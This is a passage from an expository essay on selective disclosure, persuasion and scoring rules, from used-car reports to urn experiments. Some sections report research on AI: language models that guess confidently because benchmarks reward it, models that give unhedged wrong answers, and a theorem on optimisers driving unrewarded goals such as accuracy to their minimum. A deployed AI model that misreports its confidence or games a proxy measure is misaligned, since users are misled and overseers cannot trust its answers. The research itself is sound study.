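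Readers who know how many stories the editor had will not be misled, because they will ignore the one they see. But they will not learn much either, and a rule that made the editor print something would not help them. Farina and colleagues assume that the audience knows how much evidence the source has, and concede that real audiences often do not. In their experiment, participants were too optimistic about the evidence they saw even when they were told how much the source had.

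*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) shows that whether an audience learns the truth from a series of such reports depends on how good the evidence is. In the paper's example, a politician wants to know whether the state of the world is Green or Blue, because each calls for a different reform. A bureaucrat who wants no reform gets two independent pieces of evidence in every period. He must show her exactly one, and he cannot forge evidence.

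If each piece of evidence points to the true colour 80% of the time and the truth is Green, both pieces will be green in 64% of periods and at least one will be green in 96%. Whatever the bureaucrat does, he will show green evidence between 64% and 96% of the time. If the truth is Blue, he will show it between 4% and 36% of the time. These ranges do not overlap, so the politician will eventually learn the truth by counting how often the evidence is green.

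If each piece is right only 60% of the time, the ranges are 36% to 84% and 16% to 64%. Both include 50%, so a bureaucrat who knows the truth can show green evidence half the time in either case, and the politician will learn nothing however long she waits. In Bird and Frug's calculation, a bureaucrat who starts out ignorant shows evidence at random for seven periods while he learns from the pieces she does not see, and after that he can stop her from learning any more. If she needs to be 95% sure before she acts, she will never reform anything. He gets the outcome he wants while showing her only genuine evidence, but she is not misled, because she knows what he is doing and stays uncertain.

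### A prosecutor who hides nothing

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a source that must report everything it finds. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone, and if an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

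The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she works out that the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%, and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

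The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. At least half of any group that the judge convicts must be guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants the group can be no larger than 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but if she didn't, he could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people to make guilt more likely, which would barely lower his conviction rate.

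The judge's beliefs are correct throughout. She thinks the probability of guilt is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Her beliefs are also undistorted, because they match exactly what the prosecutor's full evidence supports. The choice of investigation still affects her decisions because she convicts only when the probability of guilt reaches a threshold. The prosecutor loses nothing when her belief falls from 30% to zero, since she would have acquitted that defendant anyway, and he gains a conviction whenever it rises to 50%. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever investigation he chose.

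The judge gets no benefit from the investigation. She would decide 70 of 100 cases correctly without it by acquitting everyone, and she still decides 70 correctly with it, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones. But her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

A stricter judge would be harder to exploit. If she required a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions in 100, because nine in ten of those convicted would have to be guilty. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to losses such as a wrongful conviction, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. If he designed his investigation to reach 50% and she required 90%, she would acquit everyone.

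The prosecutor selects by question, because he chooses the tests before he knows their results. Selection by question does not shift beliefs in either direction on average, but this example shows that it can still shift decisions. This matters most where people act on a cutoff, as when a regulator approves a drug or a bank grants a loan.

The result also requires that the prosecutor cannot hide or alter what he finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this condition with the example of a central bank that sometimes releases its official report and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which it is reading, so it has reason to discount good news. Kamenica (2019) also limits the theory to decision-makers who understand how the source generated the information and respond to it rationally.

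### Advice that nobody can check

Buyers can check an inspection report, but people often have to rely on advice they cannot check. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that the audience cannot verify. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) restates their theory as a benchmark for language models, and the models revealed far more than the theory predicts.

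Suppose a department head knows what percentage of a budget his project needs, and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The finance director wants to grant exactly that percentage, but he wants 12 points more. If she believed his figures, he would add 12. If she learned to subtract 12, he would add 24, so no exact figure he gives can be credible.

A vaguer message can be truthful. Suppose he says only whether the project needs less or more than 26%, and she grants the middle of the range he names, which is 13% or 63%. If the project needs exactly 26%, he wants 38%. Both grants are 25 points away from that, so he has no preference between them. If the project needs less, he truthfully gives the lower range, because exaggerating would bring him 63%, which is too much even for him. If it needs more, he prefers 63% and truthfully gives the higher range.

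The more his interests differ from hers, the coarser the messages have to be. Let *b* be his bias as a fraction of the whole scale, here 0.12. For him to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. In the example, the upper range is 74 points long and the lower one 26, a difference of 48. If there are *N* ranges and the shortest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. There can therefore be at most seven ranges for a bias of 1 point, four for 4 points, three for 8 and two for 12. At 25 points or more there is only one range, and she learns nothing from his message.

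They may not communicate even this well. If the director ignores everything he says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, which gives her no reason to start listening.

With two ranges, the head says nothing false and the director is right on average, but his bias means she gets less detail. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 19 points, compared with 29 if he said nothing and zero if he could prove his figures. The bias also hurts him. With two vague messages, the grant typically differs from the amount he wants by about 22 points, whereas if he could prove what the project needed, he would always get 12 points less than he wanted. He would be better off being able to prove his figures, even though he could no longer ask for more than the project needs.

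## The view that the form of the reward decides

People who hold this view blame distortion on rewards that depend on a report's content in ways that accuracy does not justify, and think that a source's other goals do no harm in themselves. The department head's figures are unreliable because a higher figure can bring him a bigger budget whether or not it is right. If the finance director could find out afterwards what his project had needed, she could pay him for accuracy. The more she paid, the less his wish for a bigger budget would affect his figures. Much of the case for this view is mathematical, because it is possible to calculate how far a reward shifts the report that serves a source best, and whether an audience can work out from that report what the source believes.

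### A score that makes honesty pay

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting the probability she actually believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* that it will rain tomorrow. Her Brier penalty is (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, so she loses (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it does not. Her employer pays her a fixed fee minus the penalty.

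If she believes that the probability of rain is *p*, the penalty she expects is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on how uncertain she is. The other part, (*r* − *p*)², is zero if she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. She therefore does best on average by reporting honestly, whatever she believes. If she thinks the probability is 0.30, her average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.22 for a report of 0.40, and 0.70 for a report of 1.

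A slightly different formula can lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between *r* and *x*, without the square. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.30 then expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − *r*) + 0.7*r*, which equals 0.3 + 0.4*r*. This is smallest when *r* is zero, so her best report is that it certainly won't rain. Her employer rewards only accuracy, but she still has a reason to misreport. This is a difficulty for the view that truth must come first, because an institution could make truth its only purpose and still get false reports by measuring accuracy badly.

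### Bonuses and lopsided penalties

Suppose an umbrella shop sponsors the forecaster and adds a bonus of 0.2 times the probability she reports to her Brier pay. If she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected pay, apart from a constant, is 0.2*r* − (*r* − *p*)². Raising *r* slightly increases her bonus at a rate of 0.2 and reduces her expected Brier pay at a rate of 2(*r* − *p*), so her total is highest when *r* = *p* + 0.1. If she believes 0.30, her best report is 0.40. Viewers who know about the bonus can subtract 0.1 to recover her belief, unless she reports 1, which is her best report for any belief of 0.9 or more.

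Her employer's Brier contract is still sound, but her incentive to exaggerate depends on everything she earns from the report, whoever pays it. The size of the exaggeration depends on how large the bonus is compared with the pay for accuracy. If her employer made the Brier penalty ten times as large, the exaggeration would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. Giving truth strict priority would remove it, but an institution can come close to removing it while still rewarding something else.

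Some bonuses do not distort her report. If the shop paid her 0.2 for every forecast she broadcast, regardless of the number, her best report would still be 0.30. The same would be true if the shop paid her 0.2 whenever it rained, because she cannot affect whether it rains.

A bonus for reaching a threshold hides more from viewers. Suppose the shop pays 0.09 for any report of at least 0.50. She loses (0.5 − *p*)² by exaggerating to 0.50, which is less than 0.09 as long as *p* is above 0.20. She will report 0.50 for every belief between 0.20 and 0.50, so even viewers who know the deal's terms cannot tell which of those beliefs she holds.

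Rewards can also weight the two kinds of error differently. A town that fears surprise floods might triple her penalty on days when it rains. Her expected loss is then 3*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r*/(1 − *r*) = 3*p*/(1 − *p*), so she reports triple the odds she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.30, or odds of 3:7, she reports odds of 9:7, or a probability of 0.5625. Residents who know the weight can divide the reported odds by three to recover 0.30. If they wrongly thought the weight was two, they would get odds of 9:14, or 0.39.

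If the town checks her forecasts only when it rains, she expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)², which is zero when *r* is 1, whatever *p* is. She will therefore forecast certain rain every day. Even residents who know the rule can't infer her beliefs, because her reports no longer vary with them. Making the penalty on rainy days a thousand times as large would have nearly the same effect, since beliefs of 0.30 and 0.60 would lead to reports of 0.998 and 0.999. Residents could in theory infer her beliefs from these reports, but not if she rounds her forecasts to whole percentages.

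| How the forecaster earns her pay | Best report if she believes 0.30 | Best report if she believes 0.60 | Can an audience that knows the rule recover her belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Brier score plus 0.2 times the report | 0.40 | 0.70 | Yes, below 0.9 |
| Brier score plus 0.09 for reports of 0.50 or more | 0.50 | 0.60 | Not between 0.20 and 0.50 |
| Triple penalty when it rains | 0.56 | 0.82 | Yes |
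| Penalty only when it rains | 1 | 1 | No |

### Questions that nobody scores

Checking forecasts only when it rains is a form of selection by answer. Selection by question has a much milder effect. Suppose the forecaster's employer scores her weekday forecasts and ignores her weekend ones. Because that choice doesn't depend on the weather, her best report on a weekday is still exactly what she believes. On weekends she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to work on the forecast. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.30, based on the season, and could find out for certain whether it will rain by studying radar images for an hour. On a weekday, that hour lowers her expected penalty by 0.21. On a weekend it makes no difference to her penalty, so she skips it and reports 0.30.

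Strictly speaking, her weekend forecasts are not distorted, because 0.30 is what her evidence supports, but her audience is less informed than it could have been. Her employer could avoid this without scoring more forecasts by choosing at random which days to score, after she has made her forecasts. Each hour of work would then be worth less to her, but she would have the same reason to work every day.

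In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this problem for employees in general. In their model, an employee divides her attention among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. He pays her a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. She dislikes risk, so he has to pay her more if her pay depends on noisy measures. In the main version of the model, she finds effort equally burdensome on every task, so paying more for one task draws her attention away from the rest.

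For example, suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and finds an hour of test preparation exactly as tiring as an hour of teaching writing. She may as well divide her time as the school asks, say 20 hours for each. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, every hour she moves from writing to test preparation earns her more without tiring her more. However small the bonus, her best plan is to stop teaching writing. The bonus may persuade her to work 44 hours instead of 40, but she will spend all 44 on test preparation.

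A school that cares enough about writing will therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary, even if its tests are accurate and its teachers respond strongly to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom find more generally that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. They think this helps explain why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A newspaper could pay one person for every wrong date or name she finds, and pay a salary to the colleague who judges whether a story is fair.

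The teacher in this example neglects writing but stays honest about the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a real ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test so that her performance rating would improve. Rewarding people on a measure gives them a reason to tamper with it as well as to work towards it, so the claim that people stay honest on scored questions holds only where they cannot tamper.

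The prediction about neglect depends on the tasks competing for effort. If the radar images that the forecaster studies on Friday also show Saturday's weather, paying her for Friday's forecast improves Saturday's too. The remedy of a fixed wage works only if people will do some work without a bonus.

### Goals that a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a harsher result about machines. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective she gives a robot. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot pursues its objective until it can make no further progress.

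If the robot ever settles, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could still lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on one that the objective includes, and raise its score, so it would not have settled.

This need not leave the person worse off overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that her losses can exceed any limit under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

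In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to their floor of zero. The objective keeps rising, from 2 to 14, so designers who watched only the objective would never notice the turning point.

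Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good. In the website example, she would stop the system at 20. Revising the objective works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

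In reports, accuracy may be one of the omitted attributes. If a chatbot's training rewards only user satisfaction, the theorem implies that accuracy will fall to its minimum. Rewarding other goals is therefore harmless only if the reward also covers accuracy, as the forecaster's Brier pay did. But the theorem assumes that every attribute uses up shared resources, whereas accuracy and satisfaction often rise together, as when a programmer asks for code and is satisfied because it runs. Real training also stops well short of the limit, and in the website example early optimisation was an improvement.

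### Why guessing pays

Tests of language models can reward false answers even though they measure only accuracy. AI researchers call a plausible false statement by a model a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

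The problem starts before grading, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. It also assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text.

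Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a date picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. The forecaster whose town checks her only when it rains has a similar incentive, because some of her errors go unpenalized. A search engine doesn't remove the model's incentive, since guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

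If a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining still earns zero, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the tester sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Giving a fraction *t* of a point for abstaining, and nothing for errors, creates the same incentive. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers.

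We learn less about a model's confidence from the penalty than we would from the Brier score. If a model answers when the threshold is 75%, we learn that its confidence is above 75%, but not whether it is 76% or 99%. Testers can narrow the range by asking again with different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues prefer setting thresholds to asking for probabilities, partly because few people want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

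The choice of score can decide which model looks better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column below is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 point |
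|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini had not given guesses that would sometimes have been right. When the testers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

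Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scores discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have dropped the safeguard. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

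Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 per question. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

### Objections, and the state of the benchmarks

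Some researchers think that no scoring system can eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They imagine a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on, which means every model makes at least one error. They also point out that no program can determine whether every computer program will eventually stop.

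OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues the opposite, that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. These claims conflict less than they seem to. The proof about programs that may never stop applies only to models that always answer yes or no, and the proof about the two lists defines any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise says it doesn't know. This program would never hallucinate but would be of little use. The proofs therefore show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not how often a model should decline. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list right-or-wrong grading as one of the causes of hallucination.

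It is also unclear how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be, because inventing a lift's load limit does more harm than inventing the expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the penalty in each question, but they concede that users rarely state one, so a model may learn to be careful only when a question mentions points. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining ignores hedged answers and small errors.

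Kalai and colleagues also did not train any models. They changed the questions given to finished models and how the answers were scored. Their results show which models a scoreboard favours, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from scoreboards. Experiments that reward abstention during training give more direct evidence on that. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looks better under the scoring they propose, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

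Benchmarks seem to have changed little. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten from prominent leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies out of ten. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, they still find that most popular tests reward guessing, but they mention a "net score" in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. This score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering only when the model is more than 50% confident.

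Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, mainly measures accuracy but also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results. As Kalai and colleagues point out, good calibration does not rule out hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

### Guesses that look like knowledge

Even if scores reward guessing, users would be safe as long as models marked their guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave 142 factual questions to five models published for anyone to run, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one with the key information missing. For example, one complete question was which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the incomplete version was "Of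 which tribe was this chief?"

The sensible reply to the incomplete version is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or said what the model had assumed.

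Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi and colleagues counted plain statements and answers containing words such as "likely" as unhedged, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Their prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

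Hedges carried some information, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But about 44% of all answers were wrong, and so were 40.2% of the unhedged ones, so the absence of a hedge would have given a user little more reason to trust an answer.

These results are what one would expect if right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, but Sadi and colleagues did not test whether grading caused them. Models that learned to write from encyclopedias and textbooks, where hedging is rare, might answer the same way however they were graded.

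### Who checks the answers

A scoring rule needs somebody who can find out the truth, which is easy for tomorrow's weather and impossible for some questions. For questions in between, the checker sometimes makes mistakes, and these change what a source should report. Suppose a checker records rain on 90% of wet days and on 20% of dry ones. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.30 will expect the checker to record rain with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Under the Brier score, her best report is 0.41, because the score rewards her for predicting what the checker will record. Viewers who know the checker's error rates can work back to 0.30. If the checker recorded rain equally often on wet and dry days, her forecasts would carry no information about the weather.

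Lenient grading weakens the penalty for guessing in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues warn that many tests use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Suppose a test sets its threshold at 75% and its grader accepts one wrong answer in five. An answer with probability *p* of being right then passes with probability *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so answering scores better on average than abstaining once *p* is above about 69%. If the grader accepted three quarters of the wrong answers, guessing would always score better on average than abstaining.

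A score that separates abstentions from wrong answers can fail if human graders still mark abstentions as wrong. The two people who rated the replies for Sadi and colleagues marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although their instructions said to count them as abstentions. They agreed closely with each other, so the usual comparison between raters did not reveal the problem. A later audit reclassified 247 replies.

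A checker can also have an interest in the answer, as the government does when it judges whether the language models it buys are truth-seeking. Even if a vendor's contract rewards only accuracy, a vendor that expects officials to mark down unwelcome answers has a reason to slant its model's answers. The forecaster has the same kind of reason to slant her forecasts when the umbrella shop pays her.

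## Whether audiences correct for what is left out

In Milgrom's model, buyers pay the right price because they assume the worst about anything a seller hides. When economists paid volunteers to play buyers and sellers, many of the buyers did not assume the worst.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas unravelling would have led them to disclose nearly everything. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

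Even a minority of credulous buyers can lead some sellers to stay silent. In the earlier example of used cars worth up to $9,000, suppose a third of buyers draw no conclusion from a missing inspection report and pay the average value of all the cars, $4,500. Owners cannot tell which kind of buyer they will meet. Unravelling then stops at cars worth $2,250. Cars below that value are worth $1,125 on average, so that is what sceptical buyers pay for a car without a report. A silent owner can therefore expect a third of $4,500 plus two thirds of $1,125, or $2,250. The owners of the least valuable quarter of the cars stay silent, and credulous buyers pay four times what those cars are worth on average.

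Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. These films tend to be below average (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), so filmgoers should treat missing reviews as a warning. The same economists studied 1,303 widely released films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue, and with disappointed fans. This is what one would expect if some filmgoers did not infer low quality from missing reviews.

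An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found that films withheld from critics before release earned 15% more at the domestic box office, but no more abroad or in DVD sales. That fits the same explanation, because reviews would usually have been published by the time a film reached foreign cinemas or DVD. But studios withheld only 7% of the films, which is odd if withholding pays so well. The draft suggests that studios overestimate how sophisticated filmgoers are. Studios may instead withhold the films whose fans never read reviews, in which case withholding may not have caused the extra revenue. Brown and colleagues accept that this kind of selection may affect their results.

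Other businesses also withhold information more often than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues cite Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurants' hygiene grade cards. This is weaker evidence about customers than the films are, because a business may have other reasons for not displaying a label.

### Choosing from ten balls or fifty

Customers can notice when a restaurant has not displayed its grade, but readers of a newspaper full of true stories get no such sign of what it left out. Farina and colleagues designed their experiment to compare hiding evidence with choosing which evidence to show.

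The players were 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had the reverse proportions, from 10% A to 45% D. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it with replacement. She could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The receiver was paid for accuracy, while the sender earned more the higher the stated probability. In some sessions the sender had no more balls than she could show, so her only choice was which to hide. In others she had ten or fifty to choose from. Both players knew how many balls she had and how many she could show.

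What the receiver should believe depends heavily on how many balls the sender has. Suppose senders always show their best balls, and a receiver sees three As. If the sender had only three balls, the probability that the urn is red is 99%. If she had ten, it is 93%, because 90% of senders with a red urn would have at least three As, compared with 7% of those with a yellow one. If she had fifty, it is only 53%, because 89% of senders with a yellow urn would also have at least three As.

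Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. When they could only hide balls, they showed about two thirds of them. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed and generally picked good ones.

Receivers discounted what they saw, but not enough. When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average, the correct figure given the urns' contents. When the sender had picked that A from fifty balls, their average guess was 64%. If every sender had shown her best ball, the right answer would have been about 50%. Some did not, so Farina and colleagues measured errors against the best possible guess given how the senders actually behaved. The table shows the receivers' average overestimate in percentage points.

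| Balls the sender had | Most she could show | Error when she showed the maximum | Error when she showed nothing | Error over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.6 | too rare to measure | 11.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 10.1 | too rare to measure | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.7 | too rare to measure | 5.3 |
| 50 | 3 | 11.3 | too rare to measure | 12.1 |

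Receivers made errors of similar size whether the sender had hidden evidence or chosen it. But choosing did more damage overall, because senders who had plenty of balls chose in almost every round, while those who could only hide did so about a third of the time. The errors were small when senders chose three balls from ten, probably because ignoring the choice skews the estimate less there. A receiver who took three As at face value would say 99% when the correct answer was about 93%.

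When the sender chose from a pool of fifty balls, receivers made about two thirds of the correction they should have made. If she could show one ball, their guesses were 17 points lower than for equally good evidence in sessions where the sender could only hide evidence, but they should have been 26 points lower. If she could show three, their guesses were 28 points lower and should have been 43 points lower.

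Audiences would have done worse without a minority of senders who seemed unwilling to mislead them. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 17% of them showed good balls if the urn was red but often showed bad ones if it was yellow. These senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who generally showed their best balls. An employer who promoted staff by their earnings in a game like this would gradually lose its most informative senders, and an audience used to them would be misled more often if it kept interpreting reports the same way.

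### Evidence that does not come to mind

An average correction of two thirds could mean that everyone corrects too little, or that some people correct fully and others not at all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found such a split, and a marked one, in a different experiment.

A computer drew six numbers, each from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average. They saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had picked, adding some from the opposite side if there were fewer than three. Enke compares this with social networks that leave out stories contradicting their users' views. Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

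In one round, the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so would average 70. The best estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. A control group saw the two 70s and gave a median answer of 110. Those who had to infer them gave a median answer of 120, halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers.

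That median doesn't show how participants split between two approaches. About 60% were best described as either correcting fully or averaging what they saw. Among those who used a consistent method, 87% did exactly one or the other. Farina and colleagues did not classify their receivers this way, but they show that a mixture of sophisticated and naive receivers would produce errors like the ones they found.

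People who fail to correct for missing numbers may find the calculation too hard, or may not think about those numbers at all. Three results lead Enke to think the second explanation matters. In one version of his experiment, he hid numbers at random, which removed the need to reason about selection, yet many participants still averaged only the visible ones. In another, he made the visible numbers more awkward to average without making the hidden ones harder to infer, and more people ignored the hidden ones. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half.

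Learning from mistakes is less reliable. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, but Enke found no sign that it helped. His participants completed six practice tasks and learned the true average and what their answers would have earned. In the urn game, receivers also saw every ball the sender had held, and in many versions they grew more sceptical as the session went on. They were still too optimistic in the last 15 of 30 rounds, which the table reports. Seeing what the source withheld may teach people more than finding out they were wrong, but newspaper readers, for example, rarely see the stories an editor rejected. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

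### Forcing sources to disclose

Governments often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory, such as by requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Farina and colleagues used their data to simulate such a rule for senders with a single ball. They measured success by the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receivers' guesses, where 1 means perfect knowledge. The rule left the correlation at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 if receivers also interpreted the evidence correctly on average.

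The gain is small partly because some senders had been honest by withholding a misleading A when the urn was yellow, and the rule would make them show it. When senders can choose from fifty balls, the rule would hardly change anything, because almost all senders already show as many as they can.

Audiences could instead specify which evidence they want, as when a recruiter asks every candidate about the same parts of their work history. This stops candidates from choosing what to show, but it can also lose information. In theory, the best three balls out of ten reveal more about the urn than three random ones, because a sender with a yellow urn will seldom have three As to show.

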